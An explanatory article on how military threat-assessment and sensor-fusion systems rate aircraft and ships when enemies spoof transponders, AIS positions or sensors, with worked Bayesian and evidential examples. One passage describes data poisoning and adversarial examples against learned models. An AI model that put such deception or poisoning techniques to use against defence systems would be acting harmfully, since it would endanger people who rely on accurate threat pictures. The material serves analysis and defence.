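# How military AI command systems assess threats when sensors may be deceived

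## From sensor readings to a threat level

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. Much of the work is finding out what is nearby and how dangerous it is. Ships, air-defence batteries and headquarters collect readings from radar, cameras, satellites, radio receivers and other sensors. Software combines the readings into one picture, which officers use to decide what to do. A threat level, or threat rating, is an estimate of how dangerous an object or situation is. It can be wrong because a sensor gave a false reading, software combined the wrong readings, a person misunderstood a screen, or an enemy caused the mistake deliberately.

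### One unknown aircraft

*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's defence science agency, describes what happens on a warship from the first radar echo to the last shot. Suppose a frigate's radar receives an echo from something 150 kilometres away.

The first step is detection. Waves, rain and birds also return radar echoes, so the radar's software reports a contact only when an echo stands out from the background. Operators can adjust the settings, but detection is almost entirely automatic.

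After a few sweeps, the software has enough echoes to start a track, its running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. It then has to match each new echo to that track or to another object. If a second sensor is following the same aircraft, the two tracks have to be merged. *Using T-Norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (2013) treats merging as a separate task with its own uncertainty. Operators under a Combat Systems Officer watch for duplicate or mixed-up tracks. The same team then classifies the contact as a surface object, an aircraft or a missile. Speed and height are usually enough to tell which, and software can propose the classification.

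It is harder to identify whose aircraft it is. In identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. NATO airspace doctrine makes Mode 5, an encrypted version of IFF, the standard for entering a theatre of operations. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean either an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

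The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) counts IFF as "positive" identification, along with visual recognition and several other physical methods. Officers may also identify aircraft by procedure. They treat an aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times as friendly, and may treat one that breaks the rules as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Hammond describes identification as typically a manual decision, but Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can assign identities automatically, with "no man in the loop". The Joint Chiefs note that automatic identification saves time in a crowded sky but can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for an enemy.

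Next the ship's Principal Warfare Officer rates each threat and, if there are several, ranks them. The officer can rank them by hand or leave it to software, depending on the number of contacts and the time left. The officer then accepts or rejects a proposal to act. American doctrine splits this decision into commit authority, which allows a unit to prepare, for example by sending a fighter to intercept, and engagement authority, which allows it to fire. A Fire Control Officer launches a weapon only after these steps, and then checks the result.

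### What fusion adds

No single sensor could carry the frigate through all these steps. Each kind of source supplies something that the others lack.

| Source | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, in darkness and through cloud | Who is flying the aircraft, and why |
| Infrared | The heat of an engine or a missile launch, without emitting a signal | Distance, unless another sensor helps |
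| Imagery | Shape, markings and activity on the ground | Whatever happens under cover or between two pictures |
| Radio and radar intercepts | The type of transmitter on board, and whether a weapon-guiding radar is on | Anything that stays silent |
| Transponder | A coded reply from a cooperating aircraft | The meaning of a missing reply |

A sensor's location also affects what it can detect. Satellites can detect missile launches far beyond the horizon of any ship. The 2019 text of the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* describes ground centres that manage the radars of a whole sector and AWACS radar aircraft that detect hostile aircraft and missile sites from above. Ships fill gaps along a coast, and the Joint Chiefs recommend linking their sensor data with missile batteries on land.

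Sensor fusion means combining sensor readings into one estimate. The usual model of this process comes from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research group. According to *DF-DM* (2024), the group introduced the model in 1987, and a 1999 revision set out levels 0 to 4. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) treats the model as the de facto standard.

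Level 0 extracts usable signals from raw measurements. Level 1 assesses single objects, such as an aircraft's height and rough type. Level 2 assesses the situation, or how objects relate to one another. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg's 2006 NATO keynote, gives the example of a fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons. An analyst who detects one can infer that it belongs to a missile battery, and therefore that there are launchers no sensor has yet picked up. Level 3 assesses threat, or more broadly impact, which covers what is likely to happen next and the consequences. Level 4 manages the system itself by redirecting its sensors, perhaps to point a camera at a doubtful track. Later versions add a Level 5 for the human user.

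Steinberg also explains why confidence falls at higher levels. Level 1 can rely on physics, since an aircraft can turn only so sharply and climb only so fast. Levels 2 and 3 rely on much weaker models of how people and organisations behave. Most of the relationships that matter at these levels can't be observed, so analysts have to infer them.

### Capability, intent and proximity

Hammond builds the threat level from capability, proximity and intent. Capability is the aircraft's ability to do damage, which depends largely on its type, weapons and fuel. Proximity is the aircraft's position relative to what is being defended. One common measure is the closest point of approach, where the two will be nearest if neither changes course or speed. Intent is whether whoever controls the aircraft means to do damage. Instead of proximity, Steinberg uses opportunity, a broader idea that includes how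 vulnerable the target is.

Sensors give fairly direct evidence of capability and proximity, but no sensor measures intent. An officer has to infer it from cues, which are single pieces of evidence such as a missing IFF reply, a heading towards the ship, an unexpected turn, an active fire-control radar or the current political climate. Most of these cues can also have an innocent explanation. For example, radar can show that an aircraft is descending, but pilots descend both to attack and to land. Hammond therefore calls the judgement "largely subjective".

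The estimate of intent still has a large effect on the result. In one of Hammond's worked examples, the target has a 0.9 probability of being capable of an attack, and a capable target has a 0.7 probability of hostile intent. Together with a few smaller assumptions, these figures give a 66 per cent probability that the target is a threat. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.2 and leaving everything else unchanged reduces that probability to about 26 per cent.

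### Noise, malfunction and deception

Noise is random error, such as when a radar places an aircraft 80 metres too far north on one sweep and 50 metres too far south on the next. Averaging the readings helps because the errors are not chosen to mislead the observer and tend to cancel out. A malfunction is a fault in equipment or software, such as a misaligned antenna or a program that swaps two tracks. It may shift every reading in the same direction, in which case averaging does not help, but engineers can often find it by checking the system against an object whose position they already know. People also introduce errors, for example through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

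Deception differs from all of these because the deceiver chooses the error that helps him, and can choose again once the defender adapts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in the essay *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, described this contrast as one between two devils. The "Augustinian" devil is disorder in nature, which is difficult but can be beaten by intelligence. The "Manichaean" devil is an opponent with "refined malice" who may bluff. Wiener had faced this problem during the Second World War, when he worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Sina Najafi, introducing an interview with the historian Peter Galison, writes that the device's success depended partly on what sort of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit.

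Steinberg concludes that a fusion system has to estimate how far to trust each source from the same evidence it uses to estimate everything else. This is because calibration works for a sensor that its owner controls but not for a source that an enemy controls, and an enemy partly controls every radar return from its aircraft.

The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes a classic way of classifying deception that is still useful. The deception researcher Barton Whaley collected cases from war and stage magic and divided every deception into hiding the real and showing the false. Camouflage nets hide the real, as does a civilian lorry body fitted over a missile launcher. Showing the false includes decoys, which are physical objects or emitters that imitate real targets or threats, and spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine.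 Hiding and showing are usually combined, because a dummy launcher works better when the real one nearby is hidden.

The Council also reports a distinction by Daniel and Herbig that is independent of Whaley's. Some deceptions increase ambiguity, leaving the victim unsure which of ten tracks is real. Others reduce ambiguity and make the victim confident in one wrong answer. Software has more trouble flagging the second kind, because when it is confident in a wrong answer, there is no obvious sign that a human should check it.

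Systems that learn from data can also be deceived through attacks on the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these attacks by when they occur. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples used to train the model. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters after the model is deployed, often in a way a person would not notice, so that the model misreads it. Unlike a good decoy, which might also fool a human analyst, an adversarial example may fool only the software. NIST excludes ordinary design flaws and inaccuracy from this category, and it cautions that most known defences are based on trial and error, with no proof that they will work.

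In a 2025 article for the Australian defence site The Forge, Shaza Arif argues that corrupt data in one channel can spoil an estimate that combines several. She recommends using independent kinds of sensor so that one attack cannot disable them all. Her military examples, such as a poisoned sonar classifier that confuses friendly and hostile ships, are hypothetical.

Llinas and Sentz (2024), in *Knowing the Enemy, Dealing with Deception, and Situation/Threat Estimation*, found plenty of relevant work on deception scattered across other fields, but relatively little by specialists in information fusion and situation management. Their review calls for more research, so some emphasis on this gap is to be expected. But the gap they describe matters because it is at Level 3, where estimates already rest on the weakest models.

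### How much one cue should count

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a belief on new evidence. It is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds of hostile after the cue = odds of hostile before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the cue is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not.

In an invented example, one unknown aircraft in a hundred is hostile, so the odds that a given aircraft is hostile start at 1 to 99. The aircraft does not answer the IFF query. Hostile aircraft fail to answer 90 per cent of the time and harmless ones 5 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. The odds become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent. Despite the strong cue, the aircraft is still probably harmless, because harmless aircraft are so much more common. In a war where half of all unknown aircraft are hostile, the same failure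 to answer would give odds of 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent.

Suppose the aircraft also ignores a radio call, which hostile aircraft do 80 per cent of the time and harmless ones 20 per cent. That ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 72 to 99, or about 42 per cent. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two silences are independent among hostile aircraft and among harmless ones. If one electrical fault has knocked out both the transponder and the radio, the second silence adds almost nothing, and 42 per cent is too high. Deception can exploit the same weakness with a decoy that has both a radar reflector and a heater, producing two cues that agree because the same person built both.

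Spoofing can make the system's likelihood ratio wrong. On the figures above, 10 per cent of hostile aircraft and 95 per cent of harmless ones give a valid IFF reply. In the wartime case, where the odds start even, a valid reply lowers the probability that an aircraft is hostile to about 10 per cent. Suppose the enemy then learns to forge replies for half of the hostile aircraft that previously gave no valid reply. Now 55 per cent of hostile aircraft reply, and the correct probability after a valid reply is about 37 per cent. A system still using the old ratio would report 10 per cent, even with working sensors and correct arithmetic.

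### False alarms and missed threats

Deciding whether to shoot requires a threshold as well as a probability. Someone has to choose that threshold, and any choice trades false alarms against missed threats. In the peacetime example, 10 of 1,000 unknown aircraft are hostile. A rule that treats every aircraft with a silent transponder as hostile catches 9 of them but also flags about 50 harmless aircraft. If the rule also requires radio silence, and the two cues are independent, it flags only about 10 harmless aircraft but misses roughly 3 of the 10 hostile ones. Unlike moving the threshold, better sensors can reduce both kinds of error at once.

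The threshold for firing depends on how much harm each error would do. If missing an attacker would be five times as bad as destroying a harmless aircraft, and firing would reliably stop the attacker, then firing does less expected harm than holding fire once the probability of hostility exceeds about 17 per cent (odds of 1 to 5). For the aircraft in the example, the probability is just below that threshold after the first silence and well above it after the second. The Joint Chiefs similarly write that a commander facing a mass raid by aircraft and cruise missiles may have to accept weaker identification and more risk of friendly fire to keep a "leaker" from reaching its target.

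An enemy who understands the trade-off can exploit both false alarms and missed threats. Cheap decoys cause false alarms, which use up the defender's missiles and give the defender a reason to raise the threshold. A higher threshold makes it easier for the real attack to get through.

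## A naval threat-rating algorithm worked through

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes a threat-rating algorithm for US Navy ships in enough detail to follow most of its steps. The work grew out of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme, which the navy began after the USS *Vincennes* mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat and the USS *Stark* failed to recognise a real one. The programme produced an experimental screen that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track. An algorithm behind the screen picked out the most threatening tracks, but experienced users thought it was too simple, so Liebhaber and his colleagues went back to study how crews judge threats.

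The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. These crews worked in a combat information centre, which typically had more than 20 consoles and up to eight screen layouts, and they still wrote critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad.

### Eighteen cues and a template

The researchers found 18 cues in use, though one person typically relied on only 6 to 13 of them for a given aircraft. They gave each cue a weight according to how often people used it and how early. Six cues stood out, in this order:

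1. Origin: the country the aircraft most likely came from.
2. IFF mode: what the transponder's signals indicate about whose aircraft it is.
3. Intelligence report: anything that intelligence staff have passed on about the aircraft.
4. Altitude: its height, and whether it is climbing or descending.
5. Proximity to an airlane: how close it is to a known commercial route.
6. Radar signature: the type of radar the aircraft itself is transmitting with.

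The other twelve include speed, course, range, closest point of approach, recent manoeuvres and whether the aircraft is carrying weapons, which the navy calls "wings dirty".

These weights measure how much attention crews pay to each cue and need not match the cues' likelihood ratios. For example, crews might look at a cue early because it is quick to read, even if it is only moderately informative.

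Crew members seemed to start by guessing what kind of aircraft they were looking at. Liebhaber and Feher call this a template. The template for an airliner contains the relevant cues, a range of normal values for each, and a baseline threat rating. The template for a tactical military aircraft has a different but overlapping set of cues. The better an aircraft fitted the template, the lower the threat rating the crew gave it.

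The algorithm copies this procedure, keeping a running threat rating from 1 (low) to 7 (high) and a running measure of how well the aircraft fits the template. Each cue moves the rating up or down from the baseline by an amount the researchers worked out from experienced participants' judgements. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8. An unexpected value also lowers the fit by the weight of the cue.

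Suppose the algorithm is rating a track with the airliner template and a baseline of 2. (Every number in this example is invented except the two speed adjustments.) Five of the six critical cues are normal, but the aircraft is at 10,000 feet, below the template's minimum of 20,000. The low altitude adds 0.5 to the rating and lowers the fit from 100 to 88 per cent. Because the fit is below 100 per cent, the algorithm goes on to the lesser cues. If the speed is 250 knots, which is normal, the rating rises by 0.2 to 2.7 and the fit rises to 93 per cent. A few more normal values bring the fit back to 100 per cent, and the algorithm stops. If the speed is 500 knots, the rating rises by 1.8 to 4.3, the fit falls again and the algorithm continues to more cues.

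In this example, the algorithm checks speed only because the altitude was abnormal. When all six critical cues match the template, it stops without adding the 1.8 points for flying at 500 knots or considering course, range or closest point of approach. This saves time on the many aircraft that are what they appear to be. But an attacker who can present six normal cues does not have to disguise the other twelve, and an attacker who gets a critical cue wrong can still end the search by presenting normal values on minor cues.

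The choice of template matters even more, because it determines which values count as normal. Liebhaber and Feher inferred that crews used templates but did not study how the crews chose them.

### Agreement with experienced crews

The researchers ran the algorithm on data from an earlier experiment and compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was .708 (p = .022), and the algorithm performed within the range of variation among the participants.

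A correlation of .708 means the two sets of ratings share about half their variation. If the p-value comes from the usual two-sided test, the comparison used only about ten pairs of ratings. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .14 to .93.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that the algorithm rates threats as a crew would, and weaker evidence that its ratings are correct. It rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones, as the people did. However, Liebhaber and Feher report no test with falsified cues, and an algorithm that matched experts perfectly would make the same mistakes they did when a deception fooled them.

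The studies give some reason to worry about this. The researchers found no evidence that anyone switched templates when the data conflicted. In about 36 per cent of the cases with unexpected data, participants explained the data in a way that fit the template. They attributed some odd readings to another cause and explained others by guessing at the pilot's intentions, which they did not always assume were innocent. Participants also reacted to particular cues more than to the overall pattern, and one unexpected value among the six critical cues was often enough to change a rating.

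Keeping a template is sensible when most odd readings come from faulty equipment or careless pilots. But a deceiver can exploit this habit by establishing the wrong template early. The crew then keeps it despite odd readings, and software that imitates the crew makes the same mistake.

Liebhaber and Feher try to counter such biases through the display. They recommend listing every cue with its raw value and a bar showing how far it raised or lowered the rating. They also recommend showing the rating as High, Medium or Low, because air-defence officers told them that a number looked more precise than the judgement behind it. Seeing the cues listed this way could help a user notice that a low rating depends on a single transponder reply. But the bars don't show which cues are easy to fake, so the user would still have to know that.

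### What an innocent explanation should cost

In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Belief Networks* (2001), Krieg distinguishes rule-based systems, which model the expert, from belief networks, which model what the expert knows about. By that distinction, the navy algorithm models the expert.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as an aircraft's identity or its IFF reply, and each arrow stands for a causal influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A new reading sets the value of one node, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the rest. The 66 per cent threat probability in the previous section came from a network of this kind with only three nodes.

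Bayesian networks handle innocent explanations differently from the navy crews. In an invented example, 5 per cent of aircraft approaching a ship are hostile and 2 per cent have engine trouble, independently of each other. The chance that an aircraft descends is 80 per cent if it is only hostile, 90 per cent if it only has engine trouble, 98 per cent if both are true and 5 per cent if neither is.

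When the crew sees the aircraft descend, the probability that it is hostile rises from 5 to 39 per cent. If the crew then confirms that its engine has failed, the probability drops back to about 5 per cent, because the failure accounts for the descent. Specialists call this "explaining away". But the descent alone makes engine trouble only 17 per cent likely. A crew that assumes engine trouble without checking will therefore treat the probability that the aircraft is hostile as about 5 per cent, when the evidence supports 39.

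A network therefore gives an innocent explanation only as much weight as the evidence supports. This does not protect against a pilot who fakes a distress call unless the designers included that possibility in the tables.

In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (2008), Johansson and Falkman reviewed the cues and algorithms others had proposed for air surveillance, then built a Bayesian network that can work with imperfect observations. They tested it on a synthetic scenario. This kind of test can show whether the ratings respond sensibly to the cues, but not how often they would be right in combat. Threat values are an input to weapon allocation, as the same researchers explain in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (2008). A wrong rating can therefore lead the defender to fire a missile it needs for another target.

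*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (2008) presents a design that uses more complex models as more reliable data become available. This is a reasonable way to cope with missing data, but it helps against deception only if the system can tell reliable data from data that an enemy has made to look reliable.

Attacks on warships are so rare that many of the probabilities in these networks have to come from expert judgement. Krieg explains that a Bayesian probability can express a person's degree of belief, which is useful when nobody can run repeated trials.

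### Leaving room for ignorance

A Bayesian network processes a figure of 50 per cent the same way whether the officer who entered it had no idea if an aircraft was friendly or had good evidence that half of such aircraft are friendly.

Dempster-Shafer theory handles this by letting evidence support a set of possibilities without dividing the support among them. The amount of support is called a mass, and the masses add up to 1. If an infrared camera detects a jet engine, the system might assign a mass of 0.7 to "fighter or airliner" and the remaining 0.3 to "anything".

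Hammond uses an evidential network, which resembles a Bayesian network but works with masses. One rule gives 10 to 30 per cent confidence that an aircraft is not friendly if it does not answer an IFF query. This translates to masses of 0.1 on "not friendly", 0.7 on "friendly" and 0.2 on "either". For comparison, Hammond gives a very approximate Bayesian version that uses a single figure of 20 per cent, which no longer shows how unsure the officer was.

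Hammond tried the method on three extreme cases from earlier work by Benavoli and colleagues, whose software he also used. The threat level runs from 0 to 10 and is the sum of two scores, hostile intent and capability. Intent gets one point each for evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures, a wartime political climate and a non-friendly identity, and two points for an active fire-control radar. Capability is the sum of scores for weapon range and the imminence of an attack.

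| Threat level | No information | Every cue reassuring | Every cue alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 56% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 23% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 9% each | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 9% | 0% | 12% |
| 8 | 9% | 0% | 16% |
| 9 | 9% | 0% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 0% | 40% |

In the alarming case, the manoeuvres, radar, countermeasures and political climate contribute five points and the imminence of attack adds two, so the level is at least 7. It could be higher, depending on the aircraft's identity and the range of its weapons, which are both uncertain.

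The first column shows a problem with the method. An officer cannot tell from masses on sets which target to deal with first, so the software has to convert them into ordinary probabilities. It uses the pignistic transformation, which divides each mass equally among the members of its set. With no information, each of the eleven levels gets 9 per cent, which is also what a Bayesian network would give if the levels were known to be equally likely. The conversion therefore discards the distinction between knowing nothing and knowing that the levels are equally likely, which was the reason for the extra mathematics. If a display showed only the average, a completely unknown aircraft would appear as a 5, in the middle of the scale. Hammond recognises that probabilities may not suit warfighters and suggests alternatives such as confidence intervals.

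The algorithm also treats deception only in a limited way. Countermeasures, which here include jamming and deception, add a point to hostile intent, but only if someone notices them. A correct IFF reply gives 95 to 100 per cent confidence that the aircraft is friendly. The uncommitted 5 per cent has to cover forged replies and every other possible error, and it stays the same whoever the enemy is. A forged reply can do only modest damage, though, because once the type of craft is known, the reply affects the rating only through the single point for a non-friendly identity. The navy crews, by contrast, ranked IFF second among all their cues.

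Hammond also adapted the network for warships but advises against drawing conclusions from its output until someone has validated the code. He had no manual for the software and thought he was probably the first to use it since the original work. The definitions also need checking, because in his table for the borrowed model the highest platform type is a rigid inflatable boat, which has one of the longest weapon ranges under the rules.

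### When two reports contradict each other

Dempster's rule combines the masses from two independent sources:

combined mass on A = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) for every pair B, C whose overlap is A, divided by (1 − K)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses from the two sources. K is the conflict, the sum of the products for pairs that don't overlap. Dividing by 1 − K removes the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

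The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a medical example in which this goes badly wrong, and it works equally well with aircraft. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "fighter" and 0.01 to "helicopter", while another assigns 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "helicopter". Helicopter is the only possibility they share, and its product is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. All the other combinations conflict, so K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, which makes a helicopter certain even though each sensor rated it very unlikely.

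Defenders of the rule can blame the inputs. The first sensor gave "airliner" no support and the second gave "fighter" none, so each ruled out the other's answer. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the likelihoods contain the same zeros. This defence is mathematically sound, but it relies heavily on whoever supplies the numbers. If an enemy can make one sensor give the true answer zero support, no amount of accurate evidence from the other sensors can restore it.

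A small allowance for unreliable sources removes the absurdity. Suppose each sensor keeps only 90 per cent of its original masses and moves the other 10 per cent to "anything". Dempster's rule then gives about 47 per cent each to fighter and airliner, 1 per cent to helicopter and 5 per cent to "anything", so an officer can see that the sensors disagree.

*Credal networks for military identification problems* (Antonucci, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2007) replaces single probabilities with ranges. It uses a credal network, equivalent to a set of Bayesian networks, to assess civil aircraft that enter Swiss no-fly zones, such as the one around the World Economic Forum in Davos. The four possible explanations are a "renegade" intent on crashing into the protected site, a provocateur, a pilot who has made a mistake and a damaged aircraft. Historical cases were scarce, so experts from the Swiss Air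 Force supplied most of the judgements behind the ranges.

Antonucci and colleagues illustrate the method with two identical sensors that each answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose each sensor is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. When the sensors agree, the probability that their answer is correct is at least 98.8 per cent. When they disagree, the probability of either answer can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, because either sensor might be perfect. An ordinary Bayesian network with both accuracies set at exactly 90 per cent would give 50 per cent.

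An enemy who can fool one of these sensors can therefore reduce the answer to "unknown". This is far better for the defender than false certainty about a helicopter, because an officer knows to look again. But it may be enough for an attacker who only needs a delay. If the enemy fools both sensors, the network reports at least 98.8 per cent for the wrong answer. A single cause that affects both sensors could produce the same error without any enemy involvement.

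The Swiss network also models each sensor's reliability, which depends on the weather, the terrain and the aircraft's height. The pilot chooses the height, so this is a step towards representing an opponent who influences what the sensors can see. But the modelled errors still come from physical resemblance, such as that between a light aircraft and a glider on a television camera, rather than from deliberate deception.

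The researchers tested the network on one simulated intrusion, in which a provocateur flew a helicopter very low without transmitting an identification code. The network ruled out a renegade and a mistaken pilot but could not distinguish a provocateur from a damaged aircraft. With better height sensors, it correctly identified the provocateur. However, it gave a renegade a probability of exactly zero, so it would also rule out a real renegade who produced the same readings.

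### A faked transponder reply

Suppose that one unknown aircraft in 20 is hostile, so the odds of hostility are 1 to 19. An unknown aircraft is flying outside the airlanes and heading for the ship. The first cue has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the second a ratio of 5. If the cues are independent, the odds become 1 × 3 × 5 to 19, or 15 to 19, which is a 44 per cent probability that the aircraft is hostile.

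Then the aircraft's transponder sends a civil reply. Airliners send one 95 per cent of the time. An enemy that doesn't try to fake a reply appears to send one only 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because of reception errors. The likelihood ratio is 5/95, or 1/19, so the probability of hostility falls to 4 per cent.

Suppose that half of all attackers fake the reply and always succeed. The other half still appear to reply 5 per cent of the time, so 52.5 per cent of attackers appear to give a civil reply. The likelihood ratio is 52.5/95, or about 0.55, and the probability falls only from 44 to 30 per cent. If the system's designers had assumed that nobody would forge the reply, it would wrongly report 4 per cent.

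In this example, the likelihood ratio of a reply is 1/19 plus the share of attackers who fake one. The table shows how the result changes with that share.

| Attackers who fake the reply | Probability of hostility after a reply | Probability of hostility after no reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 94% |
| 10% | 11% | 93% |
| 25% | 19% | 92% |
| 50% | 30% | 88% |
| All | 45% | 0% |

If every attacker fakes the reply, a reply makes the aircraft very slightly more suspicious, because a few airliners fail to send one. Silence would then prove that the aircraft was harmless, but only as long as no attacker stayed silent.

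With the 17 per cent firing threshold from the previous section, a civil reply should clear this aircraft only if fewer than about one in five attackers fake one. A navy can measure how often airliners reply by counting, but it can't settle the faking rate that way because the enemy can change it after the count.

Enemies will tend to fake the easier cues, so a cue is stronger evidence the harder it is to fake. A civil transponder code is easy to send. A correct answer to an encrypted Mode 5 query requires secret keys, which makes it much stronger evidence. Flying along an airlane needs no special equipment but restricts the attacker's route, and approaching from a neutral country may require a long detour. Staying out of weapon range is the hardest reassuring cue for an attacker to give, because it means giving up the attack for the time being. Yet the navy crews ranked range, course and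 closest point of approach below the six critical cues. Their order may have worked well against honest errors, but it lets a deceiver gain a lot from a transponder signal that is easy to fake.

The benefit of faking also depends on how much the defender trusts the cue. Attackers have a strong reason to fake a reply if it always clears an aircraft, but they would have no reason to if crews ignored replies, and a reply would then become good evidence again. No fixed likelihood ratio is therefore safe. A designer can instead have the system calculate the rating under several faking rates and warn the crew when the decision depends on which rate is correct.

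With a learned model, officers no longer have to decide how much 500 knots should add, because training finds the weights that best separate hostile from harmless aircraft in a set of recorded tracks. This could improve on the crews' weights and pick up combinations of cues that people overlook. But the model also learns how often replies were faked in the records. If no past attacker forged a reply, the model will treat a reply as strong evidence that an aircraft is harmless, like the system that reported 4 per cent. Developers can add simulated attacks to make up for the shortage of real ones, but they have to guess how often those attackers should fake the reply.

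## Spoofed positions and the prediction of trajectories

A forged transponder reply misleads a crew about whose craft they are looking at, while a forged position misleads them about where it is. Because software predicts a craft's next position from earlier ones, a forged position also misleads the crew about where the craft is going.

Most large ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system designed to prevent collisions. A ship's AIS unit takes the position from a GPS receiver and transmits it with an identity number, course and speed. Nearby ships plot this data, and shore stations pass it to tracking websites such as MarineTraffic. Warships don't have to use AIS, but many switch it on near ports and in crowded waters.

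### Warships that never left port

In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish warships apparently on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish Navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst, searched for similar cases and described the search in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*.

The false tracks looked real at first. An AIS message contains much more data than other ships' screens show, and Bergman found a pattern in the undisplayed data that was specific to the false positions. He searched a global database and found the same pattern in messages for nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

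The pattern might have been a quirk of naval transmitters, so Bergman compared the tracks with satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites work through cloud, reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres and cover any given part of Europe about every other day. He checked 15 ships from seven countries against these and other images and found no ship at any of the reported positions. He also checked the same ships at times when their AIS signals looked normal, and each time the image showed a ship in the right place. This second check shows that the images would have revealed the ships if they had been at the false positions. These checks don't prove that the other 80 or so tracks were false.

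One track showed the American survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* entering the Baltic on 23 September 2020. Four days later the ship broadcast a normal position near Virginia, which it could not have reached from the Baltic in that time.

The best-known case came in June 2021, when AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships in dock in Odesa, roughly 300 kilometres away (Bateman, 2021, *HMS Defender*). TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes a similar case on 29 June, when the American destroyer USS *Ross* was tracked five miles off the Crimean coast while a webcam showed it in Odesa. The US Navy confirmed that the ship had been in port.

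### Who made the tracks

A false AIS position can have several causes. A faulty unit may shift the coordinates and make a ship appear to be in the Himalayas. Someone may send the ship false GPS signals, so that its AIS unit broadcasts the wrong position. A crew can falsify its own broadcast, as Global Fishing Watch found four tankers doing in the Black Sea in early 2023. Someone can also insert an invented track into the data on shore, even if the ship transmits nothing.

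The evidence suggests that the warships' tracks were invented. Only shore stations picked up the suspect positions, although satellites also receive AIS. One station logged a ship more than 300 miles away, when the usual range is at most about 60. Goward (2021) adds in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship From Odessa* that no other vessels seem to have been affected, whereas GPS spoofing usually displaces every ship in an area. Bergman had already seen the organisers of a simulated sailing race feed imaginary yachts into a public AIS site, but he could not work out how the false warships entered the data, since several stations had reported them.

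Nobody has established who faked the ships' positions. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, first suspected Russia, then saw that someone had faked the positions of Russian ships too. In Iowa Public Radio's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021), he said Russia might have included its own ships to deflect suspicion, or a third party might be to blame. *AIS Spoofing in Contested Waters* (2021), a page from his laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes him as saying that the data fit a Russian pattern of disinformation, though he could not be sure. Bergman counted 11 warships from NATO and allied countries that appeared to enter Russian or disputed waters, and two Russian warships that appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. These routes would suit either someone who wants to portray NATO as the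 aggressor or someone trying to provoke Russia.

None of these accounts describes a navy acting on a false track. A navy with radar near Crimea could see that no destroyer was there. Bergman was more worried that someone might use a false track to justify an attack. On 23 June 2021, days after the faked voyage, *Defender* sailed through the disputed waters. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. The destroyer had its AIS on, so there was a public record of its course. Without that record, a forger could have shown the ship much closer to shore.

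The error in these cases arose because an unidentified person put false data into a network that did not authenticate its sources. There is no sign that the ships' own sensors failed.

### Navigation interference in 2025 and 2026

Interference with GPS itself has since become a bigger problem. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so a receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* explains that a spoofed ship then broadcasts the wrong position over AIS. An experienced crew will notice if their screen shows their own ship circling on land, but they still can't tell where the other ships are.

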